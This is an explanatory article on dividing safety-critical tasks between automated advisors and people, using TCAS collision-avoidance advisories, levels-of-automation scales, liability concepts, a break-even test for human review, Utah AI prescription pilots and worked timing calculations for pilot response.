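# Delay and responsibility when automated systems advise and people act

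## Automated advice, human action and the levels of automation between them

In many safety-critical jobs, a machine works out the right action and a person carries it out. For example, an airliner's collision-avoidance computer directs the pilot to climb, or hospital software prompts a nurse to treat a patient for sepsis. Advice is a specific action that the machine proposes but does not carry out, and execution is carrying out an action, whether by hand or by machine. Separating the two keeps a person at the controls, but it adds delay and produces errors of its own, and after an accident it can be hard to determine who is responsible for the harm. Aviation has the best data on this arrangement.

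### One resolution advisory, step by step

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard aircraft computer that acts as a last resort, independently of air traffic control. The US Congress made it compulsory for some categories of aircraft after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. European rules now require such a system on civil turbine-engined aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or have more than 19 passenger seats. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes how the system works.

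Suppose two airliners are flying towards each other at almost the same height, 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots. The TCAS on each aircraft interrogates the other's transponder, a radio unit whose replies reveal the other aircraft's distance and altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time until the two are closest, here 30 seconds. TCAS bases its alerts on this time, not on distance, so a fast jet triggers one from further away than a light aircraft does.

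A traffic advisory typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point. It prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory (RA) follows, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. An RA is an instruction to change or limit the aircraft's vertical speed.

To produce an RA, TCAS compares climbing with descending and looks for the direction that will leave enough vertical distance between the aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts at 300 to 700 feet. If both directions would do, TCAS picks the one that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude. It also keeps the required manoeuvre as small as it can. The calculation assumes that the pilot will react after a nominal delay and with a nominal acceleration. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate over a data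 link so that one crew gets an upward instruction and the other a downward one.

The crew now hears "Climb, climb", and the instruments show which vertical speeds to fly. In the conventional procedure, the pilot at the controls disconnects the autopilot and the flight director (a display of steering cues), then raises the nose until the vertical speed is in the required range. The other pilot checks these actions, and the crew radios "TCAS RA" to the controller, who answers "Roger" and must not try to change the aircraft's path. TCAS reassesses the encounter every second and may strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction. When it announces "Clear of conflict", the crew returns to its earlier clearance and tells the controller.

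Pilots have very little to decide when they receive a resolution advisory (RA). According to EUROCONTROL, they must follow it even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This applies even when they can see another aircraft, because they have little chance of telling in the moment whether it is the one that caused the RA. Under this procedure, the crew carries out a manoeuvre selected by the system, although pilots do not always comply.

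### Four steps in a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a way to describe such splits. They divided a task into four steps, which correspond roughly to the stages of human information processing. In the encounter above they look like this:

- information acquisition: TCAS interrogates the transponder and receives the replies;
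- information analysis: TCAS estimates the time to the closest point and tests whether the other aircraft is a threat;
- decision and action selection: TCAS selects a climb;
- action implementation: the pilot flies the climb.

A designer can automate each step to a different degree. The level of automation is how much of a step the machine does, and function allocation is the decision about which steps go to the machine and which to the person. Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to guide that decision. They also warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. The pilot in the example still flies the aircraft, but now to a target that a computer has set.

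A slightly earlier scheme, in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), was coarser. It combined acquisition and analysis and allowed only two levels of execution, manual or automated. This leaves out much of what matters here, such as whether the machine guides the pilot's hand and whether the pilot can stop a manoeuvre the machine has begun.

### Why a single scale does not work

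The best-known scale of automation is older than the four-step model. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on underwater vehicles and manipulator arms that people operate from a distance. It has ten levels, which EUROCONTROL's *Guidance Material* on automation words roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person takes every decision and action.
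2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if the computer so decides.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

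A hand-flown RA does not fit any level on this list. Level 4 matches how it is executed, since the person acts. But level 4 also covers a route planner whose one suggestion the user may freely ignore, whereas a pilot must normally comply with an RA and never sees the alternatives that TCAS rejected. Level 7 better matches how the action is chosen, since the computer decides and informs the person, but from level 5 upwards the computer also carries out the action. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024) make the same objection more generally in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, arguing that a system with much automation in deciding and little in executing has no unambiguous level on a one-dimensional scale.

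This difficulty matters after an accident, when an investigator who wrote down "level 4" would suggest that the pilot had weighed a proposal and accepted it. The levels 0 to 5 for automated cars, from the engineering standards body SAE International, also form a single scale and need the same caution.

### A separate scale for each step

Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg published a taxonomy in 2012 that gives every step its own levels. They developed it in SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. A letter marks the step, from A for acquisition to D for implementation, and a number marks the level. Level 0 is unaided human work, level 1 adds simple aids such as paper, and automation starts at level 2. *Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2013) contains the full definitions (HP is short for human performance).

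In the columns for acquisition (A) and analysis (B), the levels rise as control over the criteria passes from the user to the designer. At A3, the system filters information by criteria the user sets. At A4 and A5, the designer sets the criteria, and the user can see them only at A4. Similarly, the user sets the parameters for alerts at B4, and the designer sets them at B5.

In choosing an action, the system at C2 proposes one or more options, and the person may take one or think of another. At C3 the person can only pick from the system's options or ask for new ones. From C4 on, the system decides. It informs the person at C4, informs them only on request at C5, and doesn't inform them at C6.

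Execution has the most levels. At D2 the system guides the action or performs part of it, but the person starts it and keeps full control. At D3 and D4 the system runs a whole sequence once the person has activated it. From D5 up, the system starts the sequence itself. The person can modify or interrupt it at D5 but can only interrupt it at D6. At D7 the person has limited opportunities to interrupt, and at D8 the person can do nothing until the sequence ends.

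The table places four arrangements on these scales. In the hospital example, software scans patient records for signs of sepsis and proposes treatment to a nurse. In the car example, a system keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road.

| System | Acquisition | Analysis | Choice | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS, pilot flies the RA | A5 | B5 | C4 | D2 |
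| TCAS, autopilot flies the RA | A5 | B5 | C4 | D6 |
| Hospital sepsis alert | A5 | B5 | C2 | D0 |
| Lane and distance keeping | A5 | B5 | C6 | D5 |

Save and colleagues rated only aviation systems, so the ratings in the hospital and car rows come from applying their definitions, and a particular product could be rated differently. For example, an alert that shows its criteria to the nurse would be A4. The sepsis alert gets C2 because clinical staff can still choose another treatment. The car gets C6 because the system makes small steering corrections without announcing them, and D5 because the driver can steer or brake at any moment.

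Even the TCAS rating is open to dispute. Save and colleagues rated hand-flown execution D1, the level for mechanical aids without software, but Save (2014), in *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, rated it D2. The later rating fits better because the cockpit display guides execution by showing the pilot which vertical speed to fly.

The second row describes a function in service on Airbus aircraft since November 2009. If the autopilot is on when the RA arrives, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre. Save rejects the conclusion some people drew that the pilot was "no longer in the loop", because the crew must still monitor the manoeuvre, can disconnect the autopilot and has to deal with the controller afterwards. The execution column changes from D2 to D6, while the choice stays at C4.

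TCAS does an unusually large share of the choosing. Most of the air traffic controllers' tools that Save and colleagues classified stop at C2 for this step. An arrival manager, which plans the order of landings, may show that a flight needs to lose two minutes, and the controller then decides whether to slow the aircraft or lengthen its route. A late response to that tool therefore differs from a late response to an RA, because the controller may have spent the time making a real choice.

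The columns have different numbers of levels, so C4 and D4 do not represent equal amounts of automation. Ruscio and colleagues at Airbus use six levels in every column and give each number the same general meaning across columns, which makes comparison easier. They were still validating their scheme when they published it.

A more basic criticism is that levels-of-automation models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, two researchers on human-automation interaction, agree with an earlier critic on this point. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes Sheridan's own view that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective". So the taxonomy is good for recording who does what, but predicting how quickly or how well a person will do their part takes measurements.

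### Two kinds of handover

A handover is any point at which the next step passes from machine to person or back. Two kinds recur, and they make different demands on the person.

When a machine gives advice, it has already chosen an action, and the person has to carry it out. A pilot who hears "Climb, climb" does not need to work out where the other aircraft is going. In a takeover, by contrast, the person resumes control from the machine. A car that can no longer detect the lane markings may sound a warning and stop steering. The warning does not include a solution, so the driver has to look at the road, understand the situation, choose what to do and act. The driver may have to resume all four steps at once, having done none of them a moment earlier.

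Walch, Colley and Weber, in *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction*, distinguish such shifts of control from shared control and from cooperation between driver and vehicle. One difference is whether the system changes mode. With shared control, driver and machine can act on the steering at the same time, and there may be no clear moment of transfer to time.

One event can also involve both kinds. If the autopilot is on but cannot fly an RA automatically, the pilot receives the RA as advice from TCAS and takes control from the autopilot within the same few seconds.

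The response delay is the time from the advice or takeover request until the person starts to act. The time budget is the time from the same moment until the last point at which action can still prevent harm. To prevent harm, the delay must be shorter than the budget, but that may not be enough, since the person can also act too weakly or in the wrong direction. Compliance therefore means carrying out the advice in the right direction, strongly enough and in time, as judged by a stated criterion.

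### What "responsible" can mean

EUROCONTROL's *Guidance Material* states that the operator remains "fully responsible" whatever the degree of automation. EUROCONTROL also writes that a controller is no longer responsible for separating aircraft once an RA takes one of them off its clearance. Both statements are about the duties of a job. They do not settle who caused an accident, who deserves blame or who must pay, and courts have answered that last question in different ways. The following terms keep these matters apart:

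- Causal responsibility: an act, an omission or a machine's behaviour contributed to the harm.
- Moral responsibility: a person deserves blame or credit for what happened, which usually depends on what they knew and could control.
- Legal responsibility, or liability: the law attaches a consequence to the harm, such as a duty to pay damages.
- Negligence: someone who owed others a duty of care did not take the care that a reasonable person in that position would have taken, and harm resulted.
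- Design defect: the product is unreasonably dangerous even when the maker builds it exactly as planned.
- Manufacturing defect: one unit departs from the plan, for instance because of a faulty sensor.
- Warning defect: the maker did not give adequate instructions or warnings about a danger.

Causation, blame and legal liability can fall on different parties in a single accident. A pilot who descends after a resolution advisory (RA) to climb is a cause of the collision that follows. If the display was misleading, the pilot may deserve little blame, and the maker may be liable for a design defect.

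When several parties are liable for one harm, a court may have to apportion the liability, or divide it among them. How much the victim can collect from each party depends on the form of liability. If the damages are €10 million, a court might assign 30% to an airline and 70% to a manufacturer that has gone bankrupt. The victim could then collect €3 million from the airline under several liability, where each party owes only its own share, or all €10 million under joint liability, where each party owes the whole. Many legal systems combine the two as "joint and several" liability, under which the airline pays the victim in full and can then claim €7 million from the manufacturer, though it may recover little of that because the manufacturer is bankrupt.

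## Deciding which steps the machine takes and which the person keeps

Function allocation has to be considered before fault, because it determines what the machine and the person can each do when something goes wrong. Designers often make this decision without noticing. They automate whatever the technology allows and leave the rest to the person, which human-factors researchers call leftover allocation. The person then monitors the machine for long periods and takes over in the cases that were too hard to automate.

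### The procedure

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, in *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, start with two questions: is complete automation mandatory, for instance for safety reasons, and is it achievable? If the answer to either is no, someone has to divide the task. The work then goes in this order:

1. List the steps. The four-step model is a good start, but split any step that two parties would share.
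2. For each step, note who has the information, who has the authority to act on it and how much time there is.
3. Choose a level of automation for each step.
4. Check that whoever will answer for the result can also act.

Take the sepsis alert in a hospital where only doctors may prescribe antibiotics. The notes for the second point might look like this (the entries are illustrative):

| Step | Information | Authority | Time |
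|---|---|---|---|
| Collect vital signs and test results | Software, once staff have entered them | Software, under hospital policy | Continuous |
| Judge whether the patient has sepsis | Software has the trends, the nurse sees the patient | Doctor | Minutes |
| Choose a treatment | Doctor, who knows the history and allergies | Doctor | Minutes |
| Give the treatment | Nurse | Nurse, on a doctor's order | Under an hour |

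These notes suggest a high level of automation for collecting data and a low one for choosing the treatment. They also show a problem with alerting only the nurse, who would have to explain a delay in treatment but cannot order the treatment. The hospital could alert the doctor as well, or give nurses standing permission to start a fixed treatment. Better wording on the screen would not solve the problem.

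The authority column is easy to leave blank for a machine, because people can mistake its ability to do something for permission to do it. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) gives the example of an air taxi that can calculate a new route in flight. Someone still has to decide beforehand whether it may take that route without a person's approval.

The final check catches divisions of work that only seem complete. In a state pilot in Utah, software from the company Doctronic renews repeat prescriptions, and for now a physician reviews every renewal. In later phases the software will decide alone, but a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber, as Drug Topics (2026) reported. Doctronic has acknowledged that the company and its physicians are liable for problems the software causes. The company passes the check because it can change the software or switch it off,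 but a physician who never saw the prescription fails because they had no chance to stop it.

### Five requirements for a workable split

*Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) sets out five conditions that any split of work between person and machine should meet. The conditions come from a critical review of the literature, including studies of problems in operation. The paper does not offer a method for finding the best split.

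Each party must be capable of every function it receives. Most scales of automation describe what the machine can do, so designers can lose sight of what remains for the person. That is often monitoring, which people do badly. Feigh and Pritchett also point out that designers tend to ask only whether a machine can carry out a function in expected conditions, while they expect a person to answer for the outcome too. Someone who answers for a machine but cannot check it has to trust it, and if that trust is misplaced, others call it human error.

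**Each party must be able to handle all its assigned functions together.** Automation usually lowers a crew's average workload but can still create sharp peaks. When a controller changes an aircraft's route, the crew may have to reprogram the flight computer, answer the controller and find new charts, all at once. Each party's functions should also be related. A person left with a few unrelated functions has to keep track of several situations and cannot plan across them.

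Every division of steps between the machine and the person creates coordination work, such as waiting, confirming or reporting a resolution advisory to the controller. The designer has to count this work in the load on each and keep it manageable.

**The split must suit how the work unfolds.** Suppose the pilot controls the aircraft's pitch while an autothrottle controls engine power. A change in power also changes the pitch, so the pilot has to keep correcting for what the autothrottle does. A split can also be too rigid. When people have to follow a fixed sequence that does not fit the situation, they tend to work around the automation or stop using it.

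Designers must deliberately decide how to split the steps between the machine and the person. Feigh and Pritchett want them to do this early, before anyone builds the software and displays. Later, a redesign may cost so much that the organisation tries to fix a bad split with procedures and training instead.

Designers can check some of this on paper, but timing and workload problems may show up only in simulation or real operations. A companion paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, gives metrics for eight kinds of problem, including workload, interruptions and mismatches between responsibility and authority.

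### Four ways to arrange execution

The level for the execution step has the most direct effect on delay. The main choices differ in what happens if the person does nothing:

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Source of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing happens | Noticing, deciding and starting to act |
| Machine acts on consent | Nothing happens | Noticing, deciding and approving |
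| Machine acts unless the person vetoes | The machine acts when the veto period ends | The veto period |
| Machine acts and reports | The machine has already acted | None from the person |

Having the machine advise and the person act makes sense only when the person has knowledge the machine lacks and time to use it. This arrangement also keeps the person's manual skills in practice, but it adds the person's full response delay and the risk of slips in carrying out the action.

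*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) ranks displays by how forceful they are. The least forceful only show information, stronger ones recommend or interrupt, and the strongest, a "hard stop", blocks all further work until the user meets some condition. The paper advises designers to use the least forceful kind that works, because a forceful but misleading interruption can make people perform much worse.

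Requiring a person's consent suits actions that are laborious to carry out but quick to judge, such as entering a long route change. It removes manual slips and keeps a human check. However, a busy person may approve proposals without reading them. The machine then in effect acts automatically after a delay, and the record wrongly suggests that someone considered the proposal.

A veto period limits the delay, which helps when inaction is dangerous and the person may be busy or incapacitated. Its weakness is that silence can mean either that the person agreed or that nobody noticed. The period also has to be long enough for the person to make a real judgement. If a resolution advisory (RA) arrives 20 seconds before the closest point of approach, a ten-second veto period would use up half the remaining time.

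Letting the machine act and then report is the natural choice when a person couldn't realistically respond in time, and some airliners' autopilots already fly resolution advisories (RAs) this way. It also works for slow, reversible actions. A physician who reviews yesterday's prescriptions can still stop a skin cream before it does much harm, whereas reviewing a wrong climb afterward can't undo a collision it caused.

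### Who has the last word

Jalaeian and colleagues argue that when the person and the machine disagree, the person should prevail. Under their rule, "Defer to People", users are responsible for what the system does, so they must be able to take full control of it. The machine's output must also not sway people so strongly that they stop using their own judgement. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to regain control, and 346 people died in two crashes.

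If someone is held responsible for a step they cannot control, the designer can give them control, or the organisation can stop holding them responsible for it. In *On the Transition and Migration of Flight Functions in the Airspace System*, Morris and Young of NASA expect responsibility to shift from pilots to designers as automation gains authority, until designers bear almost all the operational risk.

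An override is also useless to a person without the time or information to use it. Jalaeian and colleagues accept this, and warn that overloaded people will be held responsible for automated actions they could not have controlled. They based their rules on a review of 120 articles and feedback from 21 practitioners, and say the rules still need testing in practice.

In *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026) instead propose giving authority to whichever party has the more complete and current information. They study logistics sites where a central control system directs autonomous vehicles. In their scheme, authority can pass to a vehicle when it gets close to its target, when its sensors contradict the central data or when those data are too old. If neither party has reliable information, the vehicle stops and waits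 for clearance.

A simulation tested the scheme with two vehicles approaching a transfer point that the central system, relying on an outdated message, lists as ready. Under fixed central authority, both vehicles commit to the transfer by the 12-second mark and neither can finish. Under the new scheme, one vehicle receives authority at 7 seconds, and its sensor reading corrects the central data. The control system then holds the other vehicle back, and both transfers succeed.

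This is a single scenario with hand-set thresholds, and both parties are machines. It would be harder to apply to people, because no instrument shows how current a pilot's understanding is, as a time stamp does for central data. An aircraft also cannot stop in mid-air while the parties work out who is in charge.

Where a person is involved, designers can still give authority to whoever has the better information, but they should decide in advance who that is for situations that everyone can recognise. The resolution advisory (RA) procedure does this by using spoken announcements to mark when TCAS takes precedence over the controller and when that ends. The 737 MAX case is consistent with both positions, because its software was acting on false readings from a single sensor, and a rule based on information would also have given the pilots authority.

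### A break-even test

Whether a person should execute the machine's advice depends partly on how often each of them gets it wrong. Assume for now that every failure causes the same loss and that delay costs nothing. Three probabilities then matter:

- *e* is the chance that the advice is wrong.
- *c* is the chance that the person catches wrong advice and does the right thing instead.
- *f* is the chance that the person spoils good advice, by rejecting it or carrying it out badly.

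If the machine executes its own advice, it fails whenever the advice is wrong, with probability *e*. If the person executes, failure comes from wrong advice that they miss, *e*(1 − *c*), or from good advice that they spoil, (1 − *e*)*f*. Human execution is better when

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f* < *e*, which simplifies to *e*·*c* > (1 − *e*)·*f*.

The errors caught must therefore outnumber the good advice spoiled. Errors that the person misses drop out of the comparison, because they happen under both arrangements. Here are two cases with illustrative numbers:

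| | Advice rarely wrong | Advice often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *e*, *c*, *f* | 0.02, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.05 |
| Errors caught, *e*·*c* | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Good advice spoiled, (1 − *e*)·*f* | 0.294 | 0.035 |
| Failure rate if the machine executes | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Failure rate if the person executes | 0.304 | 0.155 |

Suppose a person reviewing a machine's advice catches half of its errors but spoils 30% of its good advice. This person makes failure about fifteen times as likely when the advice is rarely wrong, but roughly halves the failure rate when it is often wrong. The break-even error rate is *e* = *f*/(*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of errors the person catches and *f* is the share of good advice they spoil. This person therefore reduces failures only if the advice is wrong more than 37.5% of the time.

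To account for delay, let *k* be the average loss per case from the person's delay, as a fraction of the loss from one failure. It is then better for the person to act when *e*·*c* > (1 − *e*)·*f* + *k*. In the example where the advice is often wrong, this requires *k* to be below 0.145. If late action is worthless and lateness occurs at random, the person can be late in about 17% of cases before the machine does better. In the example where the advice is rarely wrong, the machine does better even if the person responds instantly.

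The loss from executing wrong advice seldom equals the loss from spoiling good advice. Multiplying *e*·*c* by the first loss and (1 − *e*)·*f* by the second accounts for the difference.

Published figures, such as those from the Doctronic pilot, rarely give *e*, *c* and *f* directly. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the software recommended in the first five months. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

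The 9% disagreement rate combines errors caught with good advice delayed, so it should not be read as *e*. The test compares the two, and the 9% gives only their sum. If the second physician was always right, the first review caught errors in 3% of cases and delayed good renewals in 6%. With equal losses, the review would not be worthwhile. But a needless query takes only some of the patient's time, and the review is worthwhile if a wrong renewal does more than twice as much harm. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the percentages may be unreliable.

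The test also leaves out cases where the machine should have given advice but did not. *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) cites results for a camera system that detects debris on runways. The system found 1,566 real objects, raised 134 false alarms and missed 215 objects. About 8% of its alarms were false, so *e* is 0.08 for a controller who responds to them. It also missed 12% of the objects, and a controller who relies on alarms cannot correct those errors.

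Finally, *c* may fall as the advice improves, because people who almost never see an error may stop looking for one. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's output. Designers should therefore measure *c* and *f* with the system they intend to use, since figures from an earlier version may no longer apply.

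### Changing the split in stages

A new system has no record from which to estimate these numbers, so organisations often start with close human control and relax it later. European air traffic management has a plan of this kind that runs for two decades. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* defines four roles for the person:

- **Enhanced decision-maker (level 1):** automation shows the feasible options and the person makes every decision.
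- **Director (level 2):** automation proposes the best solution, and the person can improve it and has the final say.
- **Supervisor (level 3):** the person decides which aircraft or situations automation will handle, and can override it.
- **Safeguarder (level 4):** the system runs by itself under human supervision, and suggests a return to a lower level when it nears the limits of its design.

The roadmap puts European air traffic management at level 0 in 2030, with some machine-learning tools in use, and at level 2 in 2035. Level 4 follows by 2045 for certain phases of flight.

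Under the roadmap, people would also concentrate on situations too complex for automation, which is close to leftover allocation. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) objects to this kind of planning in *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024). It argues that operators may become more important as automation advances, because they can adapt to surprises, and that designers should treat people and technology as one system. The federation represents the people whose jobs would change, but Feigh and Pritchett's requirements support its point. SESAR JU plans to involve controllers early in the design, and whether their roles become coherent will depend largely on that work.

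EASA has a separate scale for systems that use AI, which Drogoul and Palanque describe. Level 1 is assistance, where the system augments what people can do (1A) or helps them decide and choose actions (1B). Level 2 is teaming, where the person and the system cooperate with distinct goals (2A) or work towards the same goal (2B). At level 3A the system decides and acts but the person can override it, and at 3B the person cannot. EASA's example of 3B is a system that keeps the aircraft safe once human oversight has been lost, for instance through incapacitation.

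The level numbers on the two European scales do not correspond. In the SESAR roadmap, a level 2 "director" has the final say on each solution, whereas EASA's level 2 includes systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. A specification that uses "level 2" should therefore name the scale.

EASA is also introducing its rules in stages. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, its first proposal for detailed specifications prepares the industry for levels 1 and 2, and a second was due in 2026 to add them to the rules for particular parts of aviation. Ryan reported in September 2026, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards such specific requirements. Drogoul and Palanque reproduce a timetable that puts final guidance for level 3 in 2028.

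Medicine offers a faster example. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in Becker's Hospital Review that the state had allowed software from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week. In the terms used above, the pilot moves from "machine acts on consent" to "machine acts and reports", and physicians then check fewer of the prescriptions.

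Nolla limits what can go wrong by excluding severe acne and allowing only preapproved topical treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. However, the state can relax only its own laws, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review.

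A count of patients is a weak reason to loosen control. If 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit is about 0.6%. In another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, the state's Department of Commerce also sets a minimum rate of agreement between physicians and the software. Agreement must exceed 98% over the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and 99% over the next 1,000, with monthly sampling afterwards. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would not have met the first threshold. Agreement is an imperfect measure, since the software is marked down when the physician is wrong, and errors that both make go unnoticed.

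Safety in an early phase is also weak evidence of safety in later ones. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the suspension of Doctronic's pilot. Officials refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good defence of the current phase, but not of the later one, in which the software renews prescriptions and physicians check only a random sample. The officials do require proof of safety before each step and can change or cancel the pilot.

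Each time the designer loosens human review, the division of work between person and machine changes, so the designer should check again that whoever answers for the result can also act. This depends partly on how many cases the person reviews. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, the physician will see a wrong one about once every five weeks.

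## Calculating how much time the person has to act

The break-even test represents the total loss from delay with one number, *k*. To estimate *k* for a real system, a designer has to know how much time is available and what uses it up.

### Where the time goes

The interval starts when a sensor could first pick up the hazard and ends when the danger is past. It has eight parts:

| Part | In a TCAS encounter | What the designer can change |
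|---|---|---|
| Sensing | TCAS interrogates the other aircraft | Sensor range and update rate |
| Computing | The software tests for a threat and selects an RA | Processing speed, and how much evidence the software needs |
| Presenting | The RA reaches the loudspeaker and display | Delays in the display system |
| Noticing | The pilot hears "Climb, climb" | Loudness, position, an earlier warning |
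| Understanding | The pilot takes in the direction and the vertical speed | Simplicity of the advice |
| Deciding | The pilot commits to following it | Procedures, number of options |
| Moving the control | The pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls | Layout of the controls, or automatic execution |
| System response | The aircraft pitches up and gains height | Strength of the manoeuvre, within physical limits |

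For the action to succeed, the parts must fit into the time there is:

sensing + computing + presenting + noticing + understanding + deciding + moving + system response ≤ time until harm

The response delay is the time a person takes to notice, understand, decide and move the control. The time budget is what remains for these four steps after subtracting the time the machine and the vehicle take, so it can be much shorter than the warning time.

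Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its sensors detect a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. At that speed, it will hit the lorry in 6.7 seconds. The car needs 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so the driver must start braking within the first 125 metres, or 4.2 seconds. If the car takes half a second to recognise the lorry and sound a warning, the driver has 3.7 seconds after the warning to start braking.

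The longest delay is sometimes the system's wait for new data rather than the person's response. TCAS updates its data on a nearby aircraft every second, or every five seconds if the aircraft poses little threat, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). A hospital's sepsis software has to wait for staff to enter vital signs. If they do so every four hours, a change goes unrecorded for two hours on average, and a clearer screen that saves the nurse ten seconds would barely shorten the total delay.

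With remotely piloted aircraft, the radio link delays both the advice to the pilot and the command to the aircraft. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025), a simulation study, allows 4 seconds for a quick response, including both transmissions, and 12 seconds for a slow one in which the pilot may also talk to a controller. An automatic response on board takes 1 second.

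### A TCAS climb in numbers

TCAS plans for a pilot who starts to respond after 5 seconds and changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared. A typical climb RA requires 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. If the aircraft is flying level and the closest point is 25 seconds away, the climb goes like this:

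1. For 5 seconds the aircraft stays level.
2. Over the next 3.1 seconds it accelerates to 25 feet per second and gains 39 feet.
3. For the remaining 16.9 seconds it climbs steadily and gains 422 feet.

The total is about 460 feet. If the pilot starts after 10 seconds, the steady climb lasts only 11.9 seconds and the total falls to about 335 feet. In general, for a warning time *T*, a delay *d*, a required vertical speed *v* and an acceleration *a*,

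height gained = *v* × (*T* − *d* − *v*/2*a*).

The aircraft therefore loses 25 feet for each second of delay. It loses more if it is already moving the wrong way. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute that has to climb at the same rate loses 50 feet per second, because it keeps descending until the pilot acts.

Whether 335 feet is enough depends on altitude. The first three columns below give EUROCONTROL's list of RA warning times and the vertical separation TCAS aims for in each altitude band. The last two columns apply the formula to two aircraft flying level at the same height, only one of which then climbs.

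| Altitude | Warning time | Target separation | Height gained if the pilot starts at 5 s | Latest start that reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 15 s | 300 ft | 211 ft | 1.4 s |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 20 s | 300 ft | 336 ft | 6.4 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 25 s | 350 ft | 461 ft | 9.4 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 30 s | 400 ft | 586 ft | 12.4 s |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 35 s | 600 ft | 711 ft | 9.4 s |
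| Above 42,000 ft | 35 s | 700 ft | 711 ft | 5.4 s |

In the 25-second case, the pilot has 9.4 seconds to act, because the aircraft needs the other 15.6 seconds to gain 350 feet. A longer warning doesn't always give the pilot more time. TCAS gives its longest warning above 42,000 feet, but the aircraft has to gain more height there, so the pilot has only 5.4 seconds.

In the lowest band, even a pilot who responds on time falls short of the target in this geometry. Reaching it then depends on an existing height difference or on the other aircraft manoeuvring too. TCAS gives no RAs below about 1,000 feet above ground. At any height, a sudden manoeuvre by either aircraft can make the warning time much shorter than the table shows.

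A pilot can miss the target and still avoid a collision. Safety studies define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In the 25-second case, the pilot would have to wait more than 19 seconds to come that close vertically. But some of the margin covers errors in the measured altitude. The standards allow altimeter errors of up to 135 feet at sea level and 285 feet at 40,000 feet, according to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a simulation study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

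The formula also shows that settling at too low a climb rate matters more than pulling up too gently. In the 25-second case, a pilot who pulls half as hard loses 39 feet, about the same as starting a second and a half late. A pilot who starts on time but settles at 1,000 feet per minute gains only 316 feet and misses the target.

Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS accounts for the assumed 5-second delay when it chooses the direction and strength of the RA. A pilot who takes longer to respond therefore gets an instruction suited to a faster pilot, sometimes with little height to spare.

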